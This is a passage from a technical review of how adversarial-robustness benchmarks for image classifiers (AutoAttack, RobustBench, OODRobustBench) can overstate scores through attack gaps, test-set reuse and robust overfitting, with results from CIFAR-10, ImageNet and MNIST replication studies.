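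A drop under the new attack is solid evidence, because each additional adversarial example proves that the old score was too high. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because the new attack may fail for the same reason as the old one, in which case the model has a large attack gap in all four columns. A drop larger than the reference model's also doesn't establish that anyone tuned the defense to the old attack, since an unusual architecture could have caused it. Showing attack overfitting in the strict sense would require evidence about how the designers chose the model.

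Adversarial training provides a real, small-scale version of this experiment. The form that needs the least compute uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step in the direction of the gradient's sign. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a failure it calls "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero even on the training images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tracked accuracy under both attacks while training a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and test images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed on the test images. The network's resistance to FGSM carried over to images it had never trained on, as the masking does in the thought experiment. Kang and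 Moosavi-Dezfooli therefore describe the failure as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data.

They also found that a new decision boundary had appeared in the network along the direction of the FGSM step, so a small step in that direction could now cause an error where the full step did not. FGSM always takes the full step, so it overshot the adversarial examples.

A defense can overfit to an attack without anyone intending it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an FGSM training run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. Pan then measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was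 no lower at the end than at the start, while robustness under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. The FGSM training loss therefore did not favor the robust weights over the collapsed ones. Testing with three-step PGD also failed to reveal the problem, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

FGSM is a far weaker attack than AutoAttack, and training optimizes against it directly, millions of times. So catastrophic overfitting shows that attack overfitting can happen and transfer to new images, but not how often it inflates AutoAttack scores.

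### Memorized perturbations

A defense can overfit the test points by memorizing the test set. If it recognizes any image within 8/255 of a known test image and returns the stored label, it is robust on those images, whatever the attack. The attack gap is then zero, and all of the error is sampling error. Including the test images in adversarial training could partly produce the same effect.

Now suppose the defense memorizes only the altered images that AutoAttack produced in an earlier run, and corrects its answers on those. Other adversarial examples still exist close to the same photographs, so the exact robust accuracy on the test set hasn't changed, and the inflation in the measured score is part of the attack gap. But memorizing those images doesn't raise the score on new photographs. With invented numbers like those in the table above, this model might score 70% on old images with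 the old attack, 47% on new images with the old attack, 49% on old images with the new attack, and 46% on new images with the new attack.

Either change exposes the model, because the first bracket in the equation for old and new images is no longer zero. The attack gap is large on the old images and small on the new ones. Testing on new images therefore reveals an attack gap that depends on the particular test images, but not one that comes from a general property of the model. The second kind seems much more likely in practice, because masking, unlike a stored list of altered test images, can arise by accident.

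### Choosing settings by AutoAttack score

Most tuning is more innocent than this. A team trains fifty versions of a model with different settings, runs AutoAttack on each, and publishes the one with the highest score. The measured score is the sum of true robustness, sampling error and attack gap, so choosing the highest score favors versions in which any of the three is large.

How much each of the three contributes to the winner's lead depends on how much it varies among the candidates. If they vary independently and follow roughly normal distributions, each contributes to the expected lead in proportion to its variance. In a made-up example, the standard deviations are 2 points for true robustness, 1 point for the attack gap and 0.3 points for sampling error in the test images. A winner that scores 5 points above average then owes about 3.9 of those points to true robustness, 1.0 to a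 larger attack gap and 0.1 to sampling error. Different attacks tend to agree closely on models with ordinary adversarial training, so if all fifty versions use it, the attack gap may vary so little that it contributes less than sampling error.

Researchers have made such choices openly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the published robust accuracy of TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, was 56.6% on CIFAR-10 because its designers had used the version of the network, saved partway through training, that did best under attack on the test set. When Rice and colleagues repeated the training, the best saved version scored 55.9% and the final one 49.4%. They picked the best versions of their own networks in the same way. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also selected networks by accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test images,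 then scored them with a longer PGD attack.

Only a small part of that 6.5-point difference is likely to be inflation. On 10,000 images, chance moves a score by at most about one point at the 95% confidence level. The rest is a real decline late in training, as the network fits its training images more closely and gets worse on others. Rice and colleagues call this "robust overfitting", a third use of the word. It lowers test scores, so it can't explain an inflated leaderboard, although stopping early to avoid it tempts researchers to consult the test set. Deciding when to stop with a separate validation set would avoid reusing the test images, but the chosen network would still be one on which the attack used for validation does badly.

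### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

RobustBench's corruption leaderboards raise a related problem, although they involve no attacker. ImageNet-C, a standard corruption test, applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs and averages the errors. Many methods do well on it through data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach. By convention, researchers leave the 15 test corruptions out of training.

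In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued that this precaution isn't enough. Shifted copies of an image, laid over one another, look much like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur without having seen it. Training on color changes didn't help with motion blur. To test the idea more widely, they measured how similar two kinds of alteration are by comparing their average effects on the features a trained network extracts. They compared 512 combinations of simple augmentations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the error and the distance to the nearest augmentation was above 0.6.

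They then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that lay farthest from ImageNet-C in the network's features. They set the strength of these corruptions so that a model with only default augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. Lower figures in the results table are better.

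| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain over default, old | Gain over default, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (layered simple edits) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

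Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Patch Gaussian also falls behind AutoAugment, which it beat by almost six points on ImageNet-C. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new test, and three of them did better, so the new test isn't simply harder.

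Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to differ from the old ones, so the losses may be larger than they would be on a random selection. The result also depends on which ten corruptions they kept. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would hardly have improved on default augmentation. But AugMix and DeepAugment improved substantially on corruptions unlike those in the old test, so a good part of their progress was real.

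Both tests use the same ImageNet photographs, so collecting new photographs could not have revealed the problem. In that respect it resembles attack overfitting, but the scoring is closer to test-point overfitting. A corruption score averages results over a fixed list without searching for the worst case, and it can overestimate or underestimate performance on corruptions outside the list. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating augmentations as the training set of a second learning problem and corruptions as its test set. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test points, and they recommend holding back a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

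Holding back an attack would be the equivalent for adversarial robustness, but it would give less assurance. Performance on held-out corruptions is an estimate of performance on other corruptions of the same general kind. An attacker, however, needs only one method that works and doesn't pick it at random from those that researchers have published.

### Is the attack part of the metric?

One could deny that there is an attack gap at all. Every benchmark fixes some procedure, and accuracy under AutoAttack is a well-defined quantity that anyone can reproduce. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* defines adversarial accuracy as the share of samples that the chosen attacker, in this case AutoAttack, fails to turn into adversarial examples. By that definition, the measured accuracy is the true accuracy. A model that withstands all four attacks has earned its score, even if some other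 attack would succeed, because that attack is a different test. On this view, a practical benchmark can do without exact robust accuracy, which almost nobody can compute.

Croce and colleagues rank models on RobustBench by best-known robust accuracy, which would make no sense if AutoAttack were part of the definition of robust accuracy. Defining robust accuracy over all allowed changes also fits the purpose of testing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since a defense is effective only if no attack within the threat model gets past it. The exact figure is hard to compute, but it is still useful because a single new adversarial example can prove that a claimed figure is too high.

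The objection has more force when applied to rankings. If every model had the same attack gap, a fixed attack would overstate every score but still rank the defenses correctly. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that we can't assume equal gaps. Among their five digit classifiers tested at a budget of 0.1, the gap under PGD ranged from about 0.1 points to at least 2.8. Two of the five nearly tied under PGD, at 95.90% and 95.89%. The first was trained against PGD, and its exact robust accuracy could be anywhere from 92.79% to 95.79% because the solver ran out of time on some images. The second, trained with a provable bound, has an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%.

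## What repeated use of one test set does to accuracy scores

Test-point overfitting can affect any benchmark, with or without an attacker, and most research on it concerns ordinary accuracy. A test set should contain only images that played no part in designing the model. On a popular benchmark, this stops being true after the first published score, because later designers know which ideas did well on those images and build on them. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis, where "adaptive" means that earlier results influence what researchers try next.

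### How scores reveal the test set

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the hidden answers are a list of n yes-or-no labels.

1. Submit k lists of random labels and note the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give it.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted toward the public score. The final list scored clearly better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

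Nobody designs image classifiers this way, but researchers follow a milder form of the same procedure when they choose the best of many models by their test scores and combine the ideas behind them.

### Two bounds on the error

The damage is small if the designers fix all k models before seeing any score. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n random images is likely to stray from the true average. Adding up the probability of a large error for each of the k models gives

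$$\Pr\big[\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon\big]\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

For the 98 defenses in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table and its 10,000 test images, this bound is √(8.27/20,000), or about 2.0 percentage points. With 95% confidence, none of the 98 scores would be off by more than that. The bound grows like √(log k / n), so adding models raises it only slightly.

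If each model may depend on all earlier scores, the formula no longer applies, and the worst-case error grows like √(k/n). For the same 98 models, this is √(98/10,000), or about 10 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

| Number of models | Fixed in advance | Adaptive worst case, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 1 point |
| 98 | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 32 points |
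| 10,000 | 2.5 points | no useful limit |

The last row may be the most realistic, because k includes every model that anyone scored on the test images. If each of the 98 teams tried about a hundred versions, k would be close to 10,000.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, credit Dwork and colleagues with showing that some sequence of adaptively chosen models produces an error of order √(k/n). To reduce this error, Dwork and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each score before releasing it. With this noise and a later improvement in the analysis, the worst-case error falls to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, or about 3 points for 98 models, again ignoring constants.

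### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if a model beats the best one so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the designer learns only that the model did not beat it by that margin.

This works because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by the margin only a limited number of times. With a margin of 0.02, it can improve at most about 50 times, however many models people submit. This leaves few enough possible histories of the competition that the simple argument for models fixed in advance covers them all. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

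Without the constants, that comes to about 11 points for 98 models on 10,000 images and 12 points for 10,000 models. So the guarantee is no better than √(k/n) for a small leaderboard, but it barely worsens as submissions increase. Other researchers found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

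RobustBench couldn't currently use the Ladder, since anyone can download the test images with their labels and compute exact scores. But Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow it informally. If they use the test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best, they get roughly the feedback the Ladder would give.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These bounds only cover the worst case. To measure what happened in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, now known as CIFAR-10.1. The original images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. They found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and drew about 2,000 unused images in the same keyword proportions. One of them selected candidates using the original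 instructions to the student labelers, and another checked the selections. They removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

All 30 models tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from about 93% to about 85% for VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of networks, and from 97.1% to 93.0% for the best model.

A drop of eight points looks like severe overfitting, but the pattern across models doesn't fit that explanation. The best model stayed first, and no model moved more than four places. In the larger follow-up study, which also covered ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the CIFAR-10 results well:

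$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7\%$$

An improvement from 93% to 97% on the old images therefore corresponds to an improvement of nearly seven points on the new ones.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site that had supplied many of the originals, using similar search terms and upload dates. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the photographs that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. To create the new test set, ImageNetV2, the researchers chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test images.

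Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking again changed little, and the slope of the line was 1.11.

### Why a slope below one would signal overfitting

The models with the highest scores are mostly recent, and their designers could draw on years of earlier results on the same images. If part of their lead came from fitting those images, that part would disappear on new ones. Suppose ten years of work raised accuracy by 20 points on the old test set, and 8 of those points came from test-point overfitting. Only 12 points would carry over to new images, so plotting new accuracy against old would give a slope of 0.6. In an extreme case, accuracy on new images would stop rising while the published scores kept improving.

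Recht and colleagues found slopes above one on both benchmarks and concluded that the drops came mainly from slightly harder images. Three of the checks in their 2018 study support this for CIFAR-10.

- Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Near-duplicates of training images make up about 8% of the old test set, and they explain at most one point of the drop.
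- Three networks were retrained with the old test images mixed into the training data and part of the old training data held out for testing. They scored about as well on the held-out images as on the old test set, which would be surprising if their designs suited only those 10,000 test images.

A slope above one doesn't rule out overfitting, though. If the new images were hard enough to double every model's errors, the slope would be 2 without any overfitting. Mild overfitting could then lower it to 1.7, which is still above one. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have caused about the same accuracy drop in every model, which would lower the line without changing its slope. They wrote that ruling this out would require new test images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

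### The dispute over ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 was puzzling because its photographs seemed no harder than the original ones. Their average selection frequency was 73%, against 71% for the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets had been poorly matched, because about ten workers per photograph give only a noisy measurement of selection frequency.

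Suppose eight out of ten workers select a photograph. If it comes from a pool of mostly unclear pictures, the high count is probably due to chance, and a second group of workers would select it less often. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered out unclear pictures, its true selection frequency is probably higher. Matching photographs from the two sources by measured frequency therefore pairs each ImageNet photograph with a new one that is, on average, less clear.

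Engstrom and colleagues showed every ImageNetV2 photograph and a subset of the original ImageNet ones to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, reversing the earlier order. They also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers per photograph instead of ten. Using fewer workers adds noise, which should make the bias worse, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

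After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. Both groups therefore attribute most of the drop to harder images, but they disagree about how those images got in. The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell to 1.01 ± 0.09. That range includes 0.95, which would mean slight overfitting. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting and other differences between the two sets of photographs.

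### Evidence from Kaggle and MNIST

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids the matching problem by splitting each test set in two at the start. Participants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their score on the public part. Scores on the private part determine the winner after the competition closes. If the split is random, the two parts differ only by chance, so public scores that are consistently better than private ones indicate test-point overfitting.

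Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little or no overfitting across submissions as a whole. The highest-scoring submissions may have overfitted, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause, such as a test set of only 500 examples or, in a competition on brain recordings, data split by person rather than at random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the platform's data, likewise finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

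Unlike Kaggle participants, designers working on CIFAR-10 have the test labels. MNIST's test labels are also public, which makes it a closer parallel, and it has been in use for longer. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original government collection of handwriting. They refined their image processing until it reproduced the known MNIST digits almost pixel for pixel. The table compares error rates on the two sets of digits for models trained on the original MNIST data.

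| Model | Error on the 10,000 public digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |

Every model scores 0.1 to 0.4 points lower on the lost digits. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far milder than people had feared. Still, VGG-11 makes over 40% more errors, which isn't negligible. Some of the difference may arise because the lost digits are a little harder, rather than from reuse of the test set. The k-nearest-neighbors method also does worse on them, although it has little to overfit. It labels a digit by looking up the most similar training digits, and its main setting is how many to look up.

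The ranking of the models was almost unchanged. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to testing every model on the same digits. An unusually easy digit helps all the models, so it raises their scores without changing the differences between them. In their example, two models make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits and disagree on only 50. The conclusion that the second model is better would still hold after more than 4,500 such comparisons on the same test set, but after about 50 experiments the models' individual error rates would be too uncertain to tell them apart.

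### Why reuse did so little harm

The measured effects are far smaller than the adaptive worst case, partly because most models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 97.5% for 20 networks from an automated architecture search. Those networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%, so independent errors would have given about 94%.

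Choosing the best of k models inflates the score only if luck affects them differently. If a test set happens to contain many easy cat images, similar models all benefit, so picking the highest score inflates the result little further. For ImageNet's 50,000 images and models fixed in advance, Mania and colleagues found that the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models before the risk that any score is off by a full percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the observed similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. They extended the argument to adaptively chosen models by assuming that everything a designer might try falls into a limited number of groups of similar models.

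A test set is also harder to overfit when it has more classes. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but rarely with 1,000, so each score reveals much less about the hidden labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of queries needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

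Real designers know a lot about the labels, which removes some of this protection. If a good model narrows an image down to two likely classes, guessing its label is a two-class problem again. Feldman and colleagues used this narrowing in a deliberate attack on ImageNet, starting from the outputs of a standard model with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries, and they doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident.

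The labels of CIFAR-10's test images are public, so only honest habits stop a designer from training on them and scoring 100%. The theory about hidden labels helps explain why researchers who only look at scores have overfit the test set so little, but it doesn't apply to someone who trains on the labels.

### Protections that don't extend to the attack

All of these results are about which images are in the test set. They do apply to robust accuracy in one respect. Under a fixed attack each image counts as 1 or 0, just as in ordinary testing, so Hoeffding's inequality works as before. For 98 defenses fixed in advance, every AutoAttack score would be within about two points of what AutoAttack would measure on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. But that is a limit on the difference between two AutoAttack scores. The gradient-masking network imagined in the previous section, with 70%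 measured and 40% exact robust accuracy, satisfies it easily. (Whether real defenses keep their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is a separate question, which takes an experiment to answer.)

Testing every model on the same images cancels out the luck they share, which is why rankings stay valid longer than individual scores. It doesn't cancel out the attack gap unless the gap is the same size for every model. AutoAttack probably misses similar numbers of adversarial examples for networks with the same kind of adversarial training, which may make comparisons between them more reliable. This doesn't apply to defenses with unusual designs, for which the results of AutoAttack's four attacks differed most in 2020.

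Having more classes makes hidden labels harder to guess, but it could also make the attack gap larger, because there are more wrong classes for an attacker to target. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine of the 999 wrong classes, so an adversarial example that leads to one of the others is easier to miss.

Keeping the test set secret and limiting feedback, as the Ladder does, protects only the test images. AutoAttack is public software that runs on any photograph, so a team can collect its own photographs, run the attack on them thousands of times, adjust its defense until the attack fails, and then submit a single model. The bounds on test-set reuse count only that submission, so k = 1 despite all the earlier tuning.

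## Whether robustness rankings hold on new test sets

Croce and colleagues checked early on whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 carries over to other images. They ran AutoAttack on the models in RobustBench's public collection, using three test sets with the same ten classes. These were CIFAR-10.1, the replication described in the previous section; CINIC-10, which consists mostly of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels; and CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and fog to the original test images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on all three, and they describe the correlation as high for both L-infinity and L2 models.

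They show this in a plot but report no coefficients. The plot includes an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, and an outlier that extreme makes almost any set of points look more linear. A later, much larger study notes that the comparison covered only 39 models from two related families. The check makes a general collapse on new images unlikely, but it's too coarse to show whether neighboring leaderboard entries keep their order.

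### What a lower score can mean

If every model's robustness drops by about the same amount on a new test set, the new images are probably harder, as with ordinary accuracy. If the ranking changes, some models handle the differences between the old and new images worse than others. That matters to anyone choosing a model, but it can happen even if no model was tuned to the old test set.

If tuning models on the old test images caused test-point overfitting, those models would lose more accuracy than other models on fresh images from the same source. Corrupted copies of the old images are a poor test for this, because a model that happens to classify those photographs well may still do so when fog is added.

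### OODRobustBench

The larger study, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data. Of the 706 models tested, 103 came from RobustBench and 84 from other published work. The researchers trained the rest, using 20 architectures and four forms of adversarial training.

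The benchmark changes either the images (a "dataset shift") or the attack (a "threat shift"). The 23 dataset shifts are 15 corruptions, four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The six threat shifts are attacks outside the threat model the network trained for. Testing each model took 80 runs on the original images and dataset shifts (each corruption comes in five strengths) and six on the threat shifts, or about 60,700 evaluations across all models.

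Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack would have been too slow for this evaluation. On RobustBench's public models, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average. Li and colleagues also compared the attacks on shifted images for ten models, and robust accuracy under MM5 was never more than 0.4 points higher than under AutoAttack.

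Robust accuracy fell substantially under both kinds of shift.

| Models | Average fall, dataset shifts | Average fall, threat shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 27 points | 22 points |

Among the dataset shifts, the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models dropped most on CIFAR10-R, a set of drawings and other artistic renditions (38 points), followed by images with reduced contrast (32 points) and fog (30 points).

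Even so, the original scores predicted most of the new ones well. For most dataset shifts, R² was above 0.9, meaning that a straight line through the old and new scores accounts for over 90% of the variation in the new ones. Averaged over all dataset shifts, the figures that Li and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 L-infinity models imply roughly this line:

$$\text{robust accuracy under dataset shift}=0.71\times\text{original robust accuracy}-5.2\%$$

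A slope below one could indicate overfitting if the new test set faithfully replicated the original, but this one does not. If fog made 30% of the images unrecognizable, every model would lose about 30% of its robust accuracy, and the slope would be 0.7 even with no overfitting.

A more informative check is whether the leading models fall below the line. If reuse of the test images had inflated their scores by 5 points and left the other models' scores unchanged, the leaders would land about 3.6 points below it. The ten models with the highest original scores are all within about 1.3 points of the line and average 0.2 points below it. This is some evidence against severe test-point overfitting among these models, but it is weaker because half of the dataset-shift score comes from corrupted copies of the old test photographs.

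### High correlation and close rankings

A high R² doesn't guarantee that close competitors keep their order. Among those ten leaders, the top two keep their places under the dataset shifts, but the next five change order. Those five originally scored between 66.0% and 67.7%, and their new scores range only from 42.3% to 42.7%, so the new order may be no more meaningful than the old one.

The correlation is also partly a result of including many weak models, which widens the spread of scores. Suppose original scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and new scores scatter by 2 points around a line with a slope of 0.6. R² is then 0.9. Among similar models whose original scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same line and scatter give an R² of about 0.26.

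Li and colleagues saw something like this in their data. The fit was weak for CIFAR10-R, noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because standard networks misclassify them. The fit for several of these shifts got worse when they removed the weaker models, most of which they had trained themselves. The models that depart from the line are mostly strong published ones, which use more varied training methods.

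### Two large changes in rank

Li and colleagues rank models by the average of their dataset-shift and threat-shift scores. Two models moved far from their original ranks. The table lists each above a model with the same architecture and nearly the same original score.

| Training method | Original | Dataset shifts | Threat shifts | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
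| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.1% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 26 | 27 |
| Hypersphere Embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 72 | 89 |

HAT, a method meant to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training, fell in the ranking because it did poorly under noise corruptions. Its robust accuracy dropped by 43 points under impulse noise, 46 under Gaussian noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with 12, 9 and 8 for the average model. Noise makes up three of the 15 corruptions, and corruptions make up half of the dataset-shift score, so HAT's excess loss lowers that score by about 3.3 points. This is enough to explain its whole deficit against the model below it in the table. With an average loss under noise, HAT would have ranked between 27th and 35th.

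The three other HAT-trained networks on RobustBench don't show this collapse. Li and colleagues saw similar collapses in models trained with certain data augmentations but didn't establish the cause.

Hypersphere Embedding makes a network's class scores depend on angles between vectors and not on their lengths. Its rise comes entirely from the threat shifts. To measure such gains, Li and colleagues define adversarial effective robustness, which is how far a model's new score lies above the score predicted from its old one:

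$$R'(f)=R_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the line fitted to a group of models. For the threat shifts, this line predicts a score of about 30.0% for Hypersphere Embedding. Its actual score was 46.2%, so its adversarial effective robustness is 16.2 points. For the dataset shifts, its effective robustness is −0.7 points.

Part of the gain may come from attacks that were poorly suited to this model. Li and colleagues ran the unforeseen attacks with settings from earlier work. Croce and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 70 points, which suggests that its scores for the ten classes are very close together. An attack with settings chosen for ordinary networks might fail to find inputs that fool such a model.

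Neither change in rank is evidence that designers overfitted the test images. HAT failed on noisy copies of the same photographs, and Hypersphere Embedding moved up on the original photographs under different attacks.

The threat shifts do show that a ranking depends heavily on the threat model. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity changes, original robust accuracy had almost no correlation with robust accuracy under StAdv or LPA, two attacks that aren't limited by a norm. StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and LPA limits a learned measure of how different two images look. The correlation was much stronger for ReColor, which changes colors, and for larger budgets and other norms. RobustBench's corruption leaderboard doesn't predict adversarial robustness either. CARD-Deck, its top method when Li and colleagues tested it, had 96.5% ordinary accuracy and 1.0% robust accuracy.

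### A weak attack on new images

Li and colleagues also confirmed, on real models, that a gap between attacks can remain on new images. These are their CIFAR-10 results for PGD with 100 iterations and for AutoAttack. The shifted scores are averages over the dataset shifts, with corruptions at medium strength.

| Model's name in RobustBench | PGD, original | AutoAttack, original | Difference | PGD, shifted | AutoAttack, shifted | Difference |
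|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong2020Fast | 46.6% | 43.2% | 3.4 | 27.6% | 24.8% | 2.8 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 52.3% | 49.3% | 3.0 | 31.7% | 29.1% | 2.6 |
| Huang2020Self | 56.2% | 52.9% | 3.3 | 34.4% | 31.7% | 2.7 |
| Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 | 58.7% | 55.6% | 3.1 | 37.8% | 34.6% | 3.2 |
| Wang2020Improving | 62.6% | 56.3% | 6.3 | 40.3% | 34.7% | 5.6 |

PGD overstates the last model's robustness by about twice as much as the others', on both sets of images. Under PGD, the last model leads the fourth by 3.9 points on the original images and 2.5 on the shifted ones, so rerunning PGD on new images would have suggested that much of the lead was real. Under AutoAttack, the lead is only 0.7 points on the original images and 0.1 on the shifted ones. Gaps measured with AutoAttack could also persist on new images even if they come from overfitting to the attack, so the correlations in both studies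 are weak evidence on attack overfitting.

### Choosing when to stop training

Robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training, can also change a ranking. Rice and colleagues repeated standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, further training of a published L-infinity model reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

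*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the decline to memorizing noise in examples the network can't learn properly. In its experiments, the network still fitted nearly all of those examples after their labels were shuffled, and robust test accuracy declined just as before. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the problem is milder with small perturbation budgets.

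A method's rank can depend on which checkpoint (saved version of the network) its designers publish. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% robust accuracy from standard adversarial training by stopping it at its best point. TRADES, which had seemed clearly better, got 56.6% with the same architecture and type of attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements in training methods.

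Those comparisons used the test set to choose the checkpoint. To see how much this inflated the scores, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on those. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set therefore inflated the score by only 0.2 points, whereas training to the end lowered it by several points.

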